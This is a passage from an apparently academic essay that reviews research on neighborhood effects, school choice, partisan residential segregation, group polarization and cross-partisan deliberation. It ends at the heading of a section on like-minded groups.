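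At first, families who moved with the vouchers felt safer and parents had better mental health, but the adults did not earn more, which disappointed people who had expected moving to lead to jobs. Chetty, Hendren and Katz returned to the experiment in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (2016), when many of the children were old enough to appear in tax records. Children who had moved before their teens were more likely to go to college and earned more. Those who had moved as teenagers did not gain, and may have lost, because they had fewer years in the new neighborhood to make up for the disruption of moving.

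Chetty and Hendren found a similar pattern without a lottery in *The Impacts of Neighborhoods on Intergenerational Mobility* (2018). They used tax records of families across the United States who moved between areas when their children were of different ages. The earlier a child arrived, the closer the child's later income came to that of people who grew up there. This also held when they compared siblings, which rules out many differences between families as the explanation, but not a change in a family's fortunes that coincided with the move.

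The Chicago housing authority demolished some public housing buildings, gave the displaced families vouchers, and left other buildings in the same projects standing. In *Moved to Opportunity* (2018), Eric Chyn compared children from both sets of buildings and found that the displaced children were more likely to work and earned more as young adults. Because their families had not chosen to leave, parental ambition cannot explain the gain. But the children who stayed had lost neighbors, so the comparison overstates the movers' gain if that loss harmed them and understates it if the loss made the project safer.

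The lack of effects on adults is a problem for one part of Wilson's account. If adults were out of work because they had lost touch with employed neighbors, moving next to such neighbors should have helped them find jobs. It may be that new neighbors take years to recommend them to an employer, or that people who move keep most of their old friends. Still, the evidence is much stronger for the part of his account about children.

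### When better-off neighbors arrive

*New research examines long-term effects of federal housing program from the 1990s* (Rosalsky, 2026) reports that many low-income families can't or won't move to better neighborhoods. The federal HOPE VI program instead improved the neighborhoods of poor families. Between 1993 and 2010, it tore down 262 distressed public housing projects and replaced them with a mix of public housing, other subsidized homes and market-rate homes. It cost $17 billion in public and private money.

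This let Chetty and colleagues study whether a place's own effect on children can change, which is what matters for those who stay. They linked public housing records to tax returns and compared about 200 rebuilt projects with projects that had not received a grant, matched by size and by residents' incomes and race. Unfunded projects were available for comparison because the program ran short of money and 43 percent of applicants never received funding.

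Fifteen years after a grant, average adult income in the rebuilt neighborhoods was 45 percent higher than in the comparison neighborhoods. All of the increase came from sorting, as better-off people moved in. Adults who had lived in the projects before the grant earned no more than they would have otherwise, and neither did adults who lived in the rebuilt public housing.

The results for children were different. Those who moved into the rebuilt public housing earned 16 percent more around age 30 than children in comparison projects. They were 17 percent more likely to attend college, and the boys were 20 percent less likely to be in prison or jail. Some rebuilt projects screened tenants more strictly and might have attracted more capable families, so the researchers compared children who had spent different numbers of years in the same project, including siblings. Each additional year in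 a rebuilt project raised later household income by 2.77 percent, or about 14 percent over the average stay of five years.

The effect of a year in a neighborhood was twice as large in adolescence as before age 12. This is compatible with the Moving to Opportunity results, in which only younger children gained. A child who moves at eight also spends adolescence in the new neighborhood, while one who moves at 16 spends only a year or two of it there.

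Richer peers seem to explain much of the gain. For each child, Chetty and colleagues looked at peers of the same age, sex and race who lived outside the project but within a mile. The program did not help children with the poorest peers, so better buildings alone were not enough. Phone location data showed residents of rebuilt projects spending more time in the surrounding neighborhood, and Facebook data showed more friendships between rich and poor children at nearby high schools. These findings support Wilson's emphasis on social isolation, at least for children.

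If contact with better-off children helps poor ones, losing that contact when better-off families leave may hurt them. The HOPE VI results are the best available evidence of this harm, but they are indirect. The program also replaced the buildings and funded child care and job training. The peers who mattered already lived nearby, and the program made it easier for children in the projects to meet them. Children in the surrounding neighborhoods did no better after higher-income tenants moved into the rebuilt projects, so having richer neighbors does not always help. The results were similar when the researchers compared the rebuilt projects with projects that had lost some buildings without being rebuilt. This suggests that losing neighbors had little effect on the children who remained in those projects, though the neighbors they lost were mostly poor.

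Chetty and colleagues also looked at neighborhoods outside the program. Poor children tended to have higher adult incomes if their neighborhood was well connected to richer ones. Rich children's adult incomes did not differ significantly with how connected their neighborhood was to poorer ones. These are correlations, but if they are causal, well-off parents gain little for their own children by moving away from poorer families, and the poorer families' children lose out.

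HOPE VI also had drawbacks for the original tenants. The rebuilt sites usually had fewer public housing units, and by 2014 only 27.6 percent of the original households had returned. New tenants received most of the gains in the rebuilt projects, although earlier studies found that the displaced children also did better in the long run. House prices nearby rose, so private tenants there probably paid more for their improved surroundings.

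### Evidence on the people left behind

Other studies include people who never moved, because they measure outcomes for whole cities or school systems. In *The Wrong Side(s) of the Tracks* (2011), Elizabeth Ananat compared cities that nineteenth-century railroads had divided in different ways. Tracks that cut a city into many enclosed areas made it easier to keep groups apart when black migrants arrived later, and builders had laid them for reasons unrelated to those migrants. Ananat found that segregation raised poverty among black residents and lowered it among white residents. Her comparison does not separate the harm caused by white families leaving from the harm caused by barriers that stopped black families from following them.

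Ellora Derenoncourt's *Can You Move to Opportunity?* (2022) concerns the northern cities that black southerners moved to between 1940 and 1970. Like Boustan, she predicted the number of arrivals from conditions in the South and earlier migration routes. Black children who later grew up in the cities with more arrivals had lower incomes as adults, and the loss was largest for men. She attributes the loss to changes in the cities, not to a different mix of families. In the same cities, more white children attended private schools, local governments spent more on police, and crime and incarceration rose. The loss fell on people who lived in cities that others were leaving, as the premise predicts. But white departures from public schools are one of several possible causes, and a city can spend more on police without anyone moving out.

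Chile provides a more direct test for schools. In 1981 its government began to pay public schools and many private ones for each pupil they enrolled, which let families move to a private school at public expense. Private schools grew much faster in some municipalities than in others, and Chang-Tai Hsieh and Miguel Urquiola compared the changes in these places in *The Effects of Generalized School Choice on Achievement and Stratification* (2006). Where private schools grew most, better-off and higher-scoring pupils tended to leave the public schools, as Labaree's argument predicts. Average achievement in those municipalities as a whole did not improve.

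Hsieh and Urquiola looked at whole municipalities because public school averages alone are misleading. Suppose 40 of a town's 100 pupils score 60 and the rest score 50, for an average of 54. If the 40 leave for a private school and nobody learns any more or less, the public school's average falls to 50. The school seems to have got worse, but the town's average is still 54.

The average can also stay the same while the stayers' scores fall. If the leavers gain three points and the stayers lose two, their scores become 63 and 48, and the town's average is still 54. The Chilean results therefore show that choice sorted pupils, but not that those who stayed learned less. Private schools may also have grown fastest where public schools were already declining, which could hide a benefit of choice.

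The result is still a problem for the argument that competition improves schools for everyone. Chile's public schools were under strong pressure for years, because they lost money with every pupil who left. If that pressure had improved schooling for both the pupils who left and those who stayed, average achievement should have risen most where private schools grew most.

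## Why Democrats and Republicans live apart

The critics' first premise covers values as well as income and race. The journalist Bill Bishop made the best-known case for it in *The Big Sort* (2008), arguing that Americans were clustering among people who lived, thought and voted as they did. He found that the share of voters living in "landslide" counties, where one presidential candidate won by at least 20 points, rose from about a quarter in 1976 to nearly half in 2004. Bishop thought people chose places that suited their way of life, with a walkable street or a large church, for example, rather than places that shared their politics. But people with the same tastes increasingly belonged to the same party, in his account, so they ended up living near others who voted as they did.

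The political scientists Samuel Abrams and Morris Fiorina replied in *The Big Sort That Wasn't* (2012) that presidential votes are a poor measure of where partisans live, because they depend on who is running. Suppose a county has 40 loyal Democrats, 30 loyal Republicans and 30 voters who could go either way. If those 30 split evenly, the Democrat wins 55 to 45. If 24 of them vote for the Democrat in the next election because they dislike the Republican candidate, the Democrat wins 64 to 36, and the county becomes a landslide county although nobody has moved. Abrams and Fiorina preferred party registration, which does not change with the candidates. By that measure, fewer people lived in lopsided counties than in the 1970s. They also doubted that neighborhoods matter enough in most Americans' social lives for sorting to do much harm.

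Registration can err in the other direction by missing a change in how people vote. Many white southerners voted for Republican presidents for years while still registered as Democrats. Counties are also too large to show whether Democrats and Republicans live on the same streets.

### How isolated voters are

Brown and Enos could study sorting at street level because they counted each voter's 1,000 nearest neighbors. After they filled in missing party affiliations, about 51 percent of voters were Democrats, 43 percent Republicans and 7 percent independents. If voters were spread evenly across the country, 43 percent of a Democrat's neighbors would be Republicans. The table compares this with the mix they found when they weighted neighbors by rank, with the nearest counting most.

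| Share of neighbors from the other party | Even spread | Most isolated tenth of voters | Median voter | Least isolated tenth of voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 43% | 5% or less | 31% | 61% or more |
| Republicans | 51% | 16% or less | 36% | 63% or more |

The median Democrat and the median Republican each have about 70 percent as many neighbors from the other party as they would if the parties were spread evenly. Brown and Enos weighted neighbors by distance and found that, for both, about three in ten encounters near home were with the other party, according to The Harvard Crimson. The most isolated tenth of Democrats have "almost zero interactions" with Republican neighbors, but Harvard Gazette's *Democrats and Republicans do live in different worlds* (2021) mistakenly reports this of the typical Democrat.

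Democrats in large, dense cities such as New York are the most isolated voters, and Republicans in rural areas are nearly as isolated. But the parties also live apart in suburbs and small cities, and even within one census tract Democrats tend to have slightly more Democratic neighbors than Republicans do. Part of the difference within tracts comes from couples and families who share a party, since it shrank but did not disappear when Brown and Enos left out people registered at the same address. The Gazette reports that 98 to 99 percent of Americans live in areas segregated by party, and that the parties mix freely in only one tract, in Loving County, Texas. A measure that finds only one such tract must count very slight unevenness as segregation.

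Race accounts for some of the pattern, since nonwhite Democrats are the most isolated group. White Democrats are about as exposed to the other party as white Republicans are. But white voters look nearly as isolated by party when only their white neighbors are counted, so racial segregation doesn't fully explain partisan segregation. Enos told the Gazette that partisan segregation would be even higher if white people were more willing to live near nonwhite people, presumably because many white Democrats now live among white Republicans.

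People also leave their neighborhoods during the day. In *Experienced partisan segregation across patterns of mobility behavior in US cities*, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) tracked phones in 11 metropolitan areas from October 2016 to April 2017. They assigned each person the 2016 vote margin of their home precinct, then measured each person's partisan exposure by averaging the margins of visitors to the shops, parks, offices and other places they visited. The county and tract where people lived accounted for between 74 percent (Miami) and 91 percent (Washington) of the variation in this exposure. People who traveled farther from home encountered a more politically mixed crowd, especially if they lived in a neighborhood that voted heavily for one party. Visiting a wider range of places did not have this effect.

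The method somewhat overstates how much home matters. It counts a Republican from a heavily Democratic precinct as a Democratic visitor everywhere, so the data miss the mixing that happens when such people meet their neighbors. Still, the result gives some support to using home addresses, and it suggests that a longer commute exposes people to more political variety than a busier social life does.

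### New voters and party switchers

Data on where voters live at one time cannot show how they came to live there. In *Sources and Extent of Rising Partisan Segregation in the U.S.*, Brown, Cantoni and colleagues (2025) followed 143 million registered voters between 2008 and 2020 in the District of Columbia and the 29 states that recorded party registration throughout that period. They used two sets of commercial voter files, covering 2008 to 2018 and 2012 to 2020, which gave similar results.

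Segregation rose between every pair of consecutive elections, from congressional districts down to census blocks. In 2008, a fifth of voters lived in the counties with the most lopsided registration. By 2018, 25.7 percent lived in counties at least that lopsided, an increase of about 6 million people. Within the average county, the dissimilarity index between Democrats and Republicans across tracts rose by 2.1 points, or 9.6 percent, which implies a rise from about 0.22 to 0.24, though the index did not rise between 2018 and 2020. The overall rise settles part of the older dispute in Bishop's favor, because it shows up in registration, the measure that Abrams and Fiorina preferred. They were right that votes exaggerate segregation. The spread of counties' presidential votes widened by 18.1 percent from 2008 to 2020, while the spread of their registration widened by 7.7 percent from 2008 to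 2018.

The dissimilarity index of 0.24 between Democrats and Republicans is less than half the 0.55 that Logan and Stults found between black and white residents of metropolitan areas in 2020. But according to the Harvard Gazette, most voters live with a level of partisan segregation above what scholars of race consider high. Both can be true because isolation, unlike dissimilarity, rises with a group's size, and each party has roughly half the voters.

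Brown and colleagues split the change in each area's Democratic share (Democrats as a percentage of registered Democrats and Republicans) into five parts to find the causes of the rise. In a county with 6,000 Democrats and 4,000 Republicans, the share stays at 60 percent if 100 people move in and 60 of them are Democrats. If 70 are Democrats, it rises by only 0.1 percentage points. If 100 Democrats reregister as Republicans, it falls by a full point, because each of them leaves one side and joins the other. Many people can therefore move without changing the balance much, as long as the newcomers' party mix is similar to that of the people already there.

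The table gives each part's percentage of the total change, first for counties from 2008 to 2018 and then for tracts from 2012 to 2020. A negative figure means the part offset some of the change.

| Source of change | Counties becoming more Democratic | Counties becoming more Republican | Tracts becoming more Democratic | Tracts becoming more Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered voters moving in and out | 12.0 | 14.1 | 22.6 | 23.3 |
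| Young people registering, older voters dying | 46.9 | 17.6 | 39.5 | 15.2 |
| Other adults joining or leaving the rolls | 41.5 | 19.6 | 31.3 | 33.7 |
| Switching between the two parties | −5.5 | 39.6 | 0.4 | 23.2 |
| Switching to or from independent | 5.2 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

In the counties that became more Democratic, new young voters were 11.9 points more Democratic than the counties had been at the start, while people who moved in were only 3.9 points more so. In the counties that became more Republican, party switching mattered almost three times as much as moving, even though only 1.35 million voters switched directly from one party to the other and about 4.5 million Democrats and Republicans moved in. The newcomers were 10.9 points less Democratic than the counties they entered, but the people who left were also less Democratic, by 5.4 points, so their departure canceled part of the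 newcomers' effect.

Moving explains more of the change in partisan segregation between tracts than between counties, because families mostly choose among neighborhoods within a county. Even between tracts, it explains less than a quarter of the change. Almost all of moving's contribution came from white voters, the only racial group among whom partisan segregation increased.

An earlier version of the study, *Causes and Extent of Increasing Partisan Segregation in the U.S.*, put the number of voters at 212 million and reached the same conclusion about moving.

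Brown and colleagues counted anyone who both moved and switched parties as a mover, which exaggerates the role of moving. But they counted only people who were already registered as movers. A 22-year-old who grows up in rural Pennsylvania and first registers in Boston counts as a new voter, and an immigrant who becomes a citizen counts as an adult joining the rolls. The Democratic share rose most in large coastal metropolitan counties, where many young people and immigrants settle, so the 12 percent share attributed to moving may understate its effect there. The party switching in Republican-trending areas is much harder to attribute to moving, since those voters stayed where they were.

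### Why political taste rarely decides a move

Americans say they would like neighbors who share their politics. In *Why Partisans Do Not Sort* (2017), Jonathan Mummolo and Clayton Nall ran two survey experiments and found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to prefer places that were Democratic, dense and racially diverse. But when they checked where people had moved, they found that partisans were not, on average, moving to more politically distinct communities.

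Mummolo and Nall explain the gap by what people put first, such as home prices, schools and the commute. A Democratic couple with two jobs and a child might be able to reach work from 40 ZIP codes, afford 12 of them, and find acceptable schools in five. They can then use politics only to choose among those five, which have similar prices, similar residents and probably similar election results. The couple may care a good deal about politics and still end up in a town that votes much like the one they left.

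Gregory Martin and Steven Webster reached a similar answer by studying voters' moves in *Does Residential Sorting Explain Geographic Polarization?* (2020). Democrats and Republicans who moved chose somewhat different neighborhoods, but they seemed to be choosing features that go with party, such as population density, rather than their neighbors' party. In a simulation of people continuing to move this way, these differences in taste were about five times too small to sustain the existing geographic divide. Martin and Webster concluded that where people live must influence their politics.

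Some evidence suggests that people leave because of their neighbors' politics. McCartney, Orellana-Li and Zhang (2024), in *Political Polarization Affects Households' Financial Decisions*, matched property deeds to voter rolls and found that homeowners were more likely to sell after someone from the opposite party moved in nearby than after someone from their own party did. This resembles white flight on a smaller scale. But a sale adds to segregation only if the seller moves somewhere more like-minded or a buyer from the newcomer's party buys the house, and the decomposition suggests that such moves have added little to segregation so far.

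### How places change voters

If moving explains so little, places themselves must make their residents vote alike. *Does Context Outweigh Individual Characteristics in Driving Voting Behavior?* (Cantoni and Pons, 2020) uses voters who moved between states and counties from 2008 to 2018 to separate the influence of places from that of the people in them. Suppose 60 percent of partisans in one state are Democrats, compared with 40 percent in another. If people who move from the second state to the first keep their party, the 20-point gap comes entirely from who lives in each state. If 7 in every 100 of them become Democrats after the move, the state itself accounts for 7 of the 20 points, or 35 percent.

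By this method, Cantoni and Pons found that location explained 37 percent of the difference in turnout between states and a slightly smaller share of the difference in party affiliation. "Location" covers election laws, local media and campaigns as well as neighbors. The estimate could also be too high if people move just as their politics are changing for another reason, such as a new job that also made them move.

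Places seem to matter most before people first vote. *The Effect of Childhood Environment on Political Behavior* (2023), by Brown, Cantoni, Pons and two coauthors, compares children who moved between the same two counties at different ages. Growing up in a county where other children were 10 percentage points more likely to become Republicans made a child almost 5 points more likely to register as one. This influence came mainly during the teenage years. It helps explain why new voters contributed so much in Democratic-trending areas, where most young people first registered with the party that was already ahead.

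### Moves since 2020

The voter files that Brown and colleagues used end in 2020, and moving was becoming more important by then. Between 2016 and 2020, moving accounted for 22 percent of the change in Democratic-trending counties and about 30 percent in Democratic-trending tracts. In Republican-trending areas, it accounted for 13 percent of the change in counties and 26 percent in tracts. New voters and party switching still mattered more.

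Remote work and the pandemic then made where people live depend less on where they work, which might have let more people act on their political tastes. Ronda Kaysen and Ethan Singer, in *Millions of Movers Reveal American Polarization in Action* (2024), examined voter registration records for people who had moved since the 2020 election. Democrats tended to move to more Democratic neighborhoods than the ones they had left, and Republicans to more Republican ones. The records don't show why people moved, and a Republican who wants a large yard and low taxes would often make the same move as one who wants Republican neighbors.

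The reaction to abortion bans is easier to connect to a political decision. After the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, several states banned nearly all abortions. *Are People Fleeing States with Abortion Bans?* (Dench, Lifchez and colleagues, 2025) estimates from postal change-of-address records that states with near-total bans were together losing about 36,000 residents a quarter because of them. People who live alone, many of them young, responded most. They left because of a state's rules, much as Tiebout and Nozick imagined people would. The loss is well under one percent of those states' population in a year, and the records do not show which party the movers belonged to.

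Neither finding overturns the earlier explanation. In a 2026 article summarizing the research, Tonin and colleagues still attribute partisan clustering to generational change in cities and conformity in rural areas, rather than to people moving for political reasons, although people do prefer like-minded places.

### Earlier moves and present parties

These results weaken the first premise of the argument about exit where it concerns political views. Places are becoming more uniform mainly because of people who stayed put or registered for the first time. If no one already registered to vote had moved between counties from 2008 to 2018, the changes in the two groups of counties would have been about 86 to 88 percent as large, all else equal. Making it harder to move would do little to stop the trend, and it would keep some people from moving to places where their party is in the minority.

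Critics of exit can answer that this accounting starts too late. By 2008 Americans had already sorted by class, race and density for generations, and those moves made the places where people now acquire a party. In *The Political Consequences of Spatial Policies* (2015), Nall found that interstate highways made suburban counties less Democratic than they would otherwise have been and widened the political gap between cities and suburbs. The counties that Brown and colleagues found pulling the country apart also differ in much besides politics:

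| Counties that added to partisan segregation, 2008 to 2018 | Becoming more Democratic | Becoming more Republican |
|---|---|---|
| People per square mile | 7,381 | 416 |
| Nonwhite residents | 54% | 24% |
| Adults with a bachelor's degree | 38% | 25% |

A teenager who registers as a Democrat in a dense, well-educated county has not moved, but her parents or grandparents probably did. On this view, exit has a delayed effect, because one generation's moves determine who lives together, and the next generation's politics come partly from the places where it grows up. The evidence on childhood supports this, as does Martin and Webster's conclusion that places shape opinion.

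The reply is strong, but it leaves out changes in the parties themselves. Coal counties in Kentucky and West Virginia had long been Democratic before they turned Republican, and across Republican-trending counties, party switching contributed more to the shift than any other factor. The Week's *A nation moving apart* traces part of the realignment to white southerners who left the Democratic Party over civil rights, and part to the culture wars of the 1970s and 1980s, which sorted liberals into one party and conservatives into the other. Earlier sorting made it possible for the parties to separate geographically, but the same neighborhoods could be politically mixed today if the parties had divided over something unrelated to density, race or education.

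The older moves are also a poor argument for restricting exit now. People moved for jobs, houses and, in many cases, distance from black neighbors, decades before anyone could know how those places would vote. Limiting moves today would preserve the pattern those moves produced. Where zoning keeps poorer families out of a suburb, letting more people move in would probably mix it more than a limit would, first by income and race, and then by party to the extent that party still follows income and race.

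## Hearing the other side, deliberation and political participation

Democrats and Republicans increasingly live apart. The critics' fourth premise is that people surrounded by the like-minded hear less disagreement and grow more extreme or more hostile. In face-to-face talk about politics, the evidence that they hear less disagreement is weaker than the evidence that they grow more extreme or more hostile.

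### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

Group polarization is the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme in the direction they already leaned after discussing an issue together. For example, people who mildly favor gun control tend to favor it strongly after discussing it with one another.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), traces the finding to experiments by J. A. F. Stoner, a management student. Stoner asked groups questions such as how likely a new company must be to succeed before someone should give up a secure job to join it. Nearly all of the groups accepted more risk than their typical member had, although most people at the time expected committees to be more cautious than their members. When members answered again in private, 39 percent had moved toward risk and 16 percent toward caution. Later researchers found that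 groups that started out cautious became more cautious.

Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that the group's pool of arguments is one-sided. Suppose six neighbors who mildly favor closing their street to cars meet to discuss it. Each has two reasons to close it that no one else has thought of, but they all have the same single reason to keep it open, that they would lose their parking spaces. By the end of the meeting, each knows twelve reasons to close the street and still only one to keep it open.

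The other explanation is social comparison. Many people like to think of themselves as a little bolder or greener than those around them. Someone who learns that the neighbors are just as green has to adopt greener views to stay ahead of them. In experiments on risk, people who learned what the others had chosen but heard no arguments shifted about half as far as people who held a discussion. This suggests that both explanations are partly right, although people may also treat others' choices as a clue to the right answer.

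Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested how discussion among like-minded people affects their political opinions. They recruited 63 Colorado citizens, liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs, and had them discuss global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups of people from the same city. Members gave their opinions anonymously before and after the discussion. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie add that opinions within each camp became more alike, even in the anonymous answers, so people were not just keeping quiet in front of the group.

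The experiment was small, had no mixed groups for comparison, and left the participants to supply their own arguments. *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015) reports a Finnish experiment in which Grönlund, Herne and Setälä gave people balanced information and a facilitator before they discussed immigration. The like-minded groups did not polarize, and people in the groups that opposed immigration became more favorable to it. Discussion among like-minded people may therefore do less harm when someone supplies the arguments the group lacks.

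Judges have to hear both sides, but the political mix of a panel still seems to affect its decisions. Sunstein cites a study of a federal appeals court in Washington, whose judges were supposed to uphold any reasonable interpretation of the law by a government agency. When most of a panel's judges were likely to be hostile to the agency for political reasons, the panel upheld the agency in 62 percent of cases if it included appointees of both parties' presidents, but in only 33 percent if all its judges were appointed by one party's presidents. Group polarization could explain the gap, but so could the fear on mixed panels that a judge from the other party would write an embarrassing dissent.

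Departures can make a group more extreme even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose the five members of a parents' group rate their support for strict discipline at 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10, an average of 6.8. If the member at 4 leaves, the average rises to 7.5. The member at 6 is now the least supportive, and if she leaves too, the average rises to 8. The three who remain also have fewer arguments to draw on at their next meeting. Sunstein notes that such exits can greatly strengthen the tendency to extremes.

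### Disagreement and taking part in politics

Cross-cutting exposure means encountering political views opposed to one's own. In *Cross-cutting Social Networks* (2002), the political scientist Diana Mutz studied its effects with a national survey and a laboratory experiment. Survey respondents who talked about politics with people they disagreed with could give more good reasons for the opposing side's views and were more willing to respect the civil liberties of groups they disliked. In the experiment, she varied whether people met views they agreed or disagreed with, and the results supported her conclusion that exposure to disagreement makes people more tolerant.

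In a second article, *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation* (2002), Mutz used surveys from the 1992 and 1996 elections and found a drawback to talking with people who disagree. In the 1996 survey, 780 people described more than 1,700 discussion partners and how much they agreed with each. People whose partners disagreed with them more were less likely to vote. In 1992, such people also took less part in activities such as donating to candidates and putting up signs, and they decided later whom to support. These differences remained when she compared people with equal interest in politics and equally strong party loyalties.

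Mutz proposed two mechanisms. The first is ambivalence: people who hear good arguments on both sides become less sure of their own and so less eager to act. She measured ambivalence from people's ratings of their two favorite candidates. On a scale from 0 to 10 where 5 is neutral, the formula is:

Ambivalence = average distance of the two ratings from 5 − difference between the two ratings

Someone who rates both candidates 9 scores 4 − 0 = 4, while someone who rates one 9 and the other 1 scores 4 − 8 = −4. Someone who rates both 5 scores 0, so the measure separates people torn between two candidates they like from people who care about neither.

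The second mechanism is the wish to avoid conflict with friends. A woman whose brother and best friend support opposing candidates will annoy one of them if she campaigns for either, so she campaigns for neither. Mutz measured this wish by asking people whether they avoided talking about politics for reasons such as disliking arguments.

Ambivalence alone explained only a small part of the link between disagreement and participation. When Mutz also accounted for the wish to avoid conflict, the link disappeared for people who did not mind arguments but remained large for people who did. Disagreement also produced ambivalence mainly among people who disliked conflict, so some of what they reported as doubt may have been reluctance to take sides. She was surprised that the pattern extended to voting, which is private. She reasons that acquaintances who ask whether you voted usually go on to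 ask for whom, and it is easier not to vote than to answer or lie.

In *Hearing the Other Side* (2006), Mutz concluded that democracies face a tradeoff, because contact with people who disagree makes citizens more tolerant but less politically active. If she was right, a defender of exit could argue that communities of like-minded people would have more active citizens. For example, a parent who agrees with the neighbors about the school can go to a school board meeting without upsetting them.

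Surveys taken at one time can't establish that hearing opposing views reduces political participation, because campaign volunteers also make like-minded friends while campaigning. Other researchers have not found the same pattern consistently. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Cross-Cutting Exposure on Political Participation* (Matthes et al., 2019) combined 48 studies with more than 70,000 participants and found no significant overall relationship between the two. The average could hide effects in particular settings, but it is hard to reconcile with a general rule that disagreement discourages participation.

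### How much disagreement people hear

The political scientist Robert Huckfeldt and his coauthors thought disagreement was much more common than the idea of sealed-off camps implies. If each person you discuss politics with has a 70 percent chance of agreeing with you, the chance that three such partners all agree with you is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. About two people in three would then have at least one partner who disagreed, even though most pairs agreed.

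Huckfeldt also argued that such disagreements last because one friend's influence on you depends on what your other friends think. A Republican with one Democratic friend and two Republican ones has support for her views, so she can go on disagreeing with the Democrat for years. *Disagreement, Ambivalence, and Engagement* (2004), which Huckfeldt wrote with two colleagues, uses survey evidence on people after the 2000 election. Some had discussion partners who all shared their choice for president, others had partners who supported another candidate, and some had nobody to discuss politics with.

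*The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere* (Mutz, 2025) provides the best evidence on change over time. She repeated her 1996 survey before the 2020 election, with the same questions in the same order.

| | 1996 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of political discussion partners (up to three) | 1.66 | 2.01 |
| People with no political discussion partner | 24% | 13% |

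In Mutz's data, almost all the growth in people's networks came from like-minded partners. The number of neutral partners fell, and the number of opponents hardly changed. Huckfeldt's simple calculation therefore overstates the effect of a larger network, because it assumes that each new partner is as likely to disagree as the last.

Partisan segregation was rising in the later part of this period. If living apart cut people off from disagreement, the number of political opponents they talked to should have fallen. Mutz found no fall, probably because people rarely choose these conversations. They have them with colleagues or relatives, regardless of who lives next door. Her survey can't rule out a small effect of neighborhoods, and it provides little information about the quality of the conversations. It includes people known online, but they made up only 2 percent of discussion partners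 in 2020.

In 1996, men, people with higher incomes and people with more education had less cross-cutting discussion, which Mutz attributes to their greater control over their networks and surroundings. The pattern for income and education still held in 2020, but by then women had less cross-cutting discussion than men. The income and education findings give the critics some support, because the people best able to leave a place they dislike also hear less disagreement.

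Tolerance fell by about 9 percent between the two surveys, and the gap between the number of reasons people could give for their own side and for the other side more than doubled. Mutz looked at like-minded and opposing partners separately and found that people with more like-minded partners were less tolerant and voted more. The number of opponents mattered much less for both tolerance and voting. She now thinks that she was wrong to emphasize opponents earlier, and that the balance between allies and opponents is what counts. This may also explain the result of the meta-analysis. If allies encourage people to vote and opponents have little effect, studies that look only at opponents will tend to find no effect.

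The revised account also means the fourth premise should change. A person can hear as much disagreement as ever and still become less tolerant, because their allies increasingly outnumber their few opponents. But Mutz did not run an experiment this time, and she acknowledges that intolerant people may seek out allies.

### What happens when opponents meet

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what a public would think if it had time and good information. Organizers recruit a random sample of citizens, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small mixed groups. Participants can also question experts and politicians. They answer the same private questionnaire before and after the event, and the group does not have to reach a decision.

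Participants in deliberative polls often change their minds, and not always in the direction they were leaning. Sunstein describes an English poll on crime in which the share who thought that imprisoning more offenders was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57 to 38 percent. Results in American polls were mixed. Support for more legal pressure on fathers to pay child support rose from 70 to 85 percent, as group polarization would predict, but support for making divorce harder went from a minority view, at 36 percent, to a majority one, at 57 percent. Briefing materials and experts probably account for some of these shifts, so deliberative polls do not show what would happen if opponents simply talked.

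The effects of deliberation also depend on the issue. In a poll in the New Haven area, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, randomly assigned whether participants first discussed airport expansion or the sharing of tax revenue between towns, so that they could separate the effect of discussing an issue from that of attending the event. Discussion had only a slight effect on opinions about the airport, which residents had argued over for years, and a much larger one on revenue sharing, which few had thought about.

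America in One Room, held in 2019, was a harder test because it covered the issues that most divided the parties. More than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy, foreign policy and the environment. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared them with a control group that answered the same questions but did not attend. The parties moved closer on many of the most divisive proposals. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the country fell from 79 to 40 percent. Participants also came to dislike the other party less.

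Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again about a year later. Participants were more politically engaged than the control group, and the two groups differed in whether and how they voted. Mutz's tradeoff would predict that hearing opponents for a weekend made participants less active, not more. But the participants had agreed to spend a weekend discussing politics, so they may have been unusually willing to tolerate disagreement. People who avoid conflict, the group for whom Mutz found the largest loss of participation, are the least likely to accept such an invitation.

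*The Promise and Pitfalls of Cross-Partisan Conversations for Reducing Affective Polarization* (Santoro and Broockman, 2022) reports two experiments in which Democrats and Republicans who did not know each other talked in pairs by video call on randomly assigned topics. In the first, pairs who talked about their perfect day felt much warmer toward the other party afterwards, but most of the effect had gone three months later. In the second, some pairs discussed why they supported their own party, which had no effect on average. Neither experiment changed people's support for democratic norms, such as accepting election results.

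Later trials suggest that talking about politics can help as well. Rossiter and Carlson (2024), in *Cross-Partisan Conversation Reduced Affective Polarization for Republicans and Democrats Even After the Contentious 2020 Election*, found that conversations between Democrats and Republicans reduced affective polarization in both parties. Fang, Heuser and Stötzer (2025), in *How in-person conversations shape political polarization*, studied a German program that matched strangers to meet and discuss divisive political questions. Participants who met someone like-minded became more extreme in their views, while those who met an opponent thought better of the other side but did not move closer on the issues.

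The German results come closest to a direct test of the premise's second claim, because they compare ordinary face-to-face meetings between political allies with those between opponents. Talking to allies made people's opinions more extreme, as in Colorado, and talking to opponents reduced hostility. But all the participants had signed up for a program about meeting political opponents. These trials concern political camps, and contact between racial and religious groups has its own, longer research literature.

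### The case for like-minded groups

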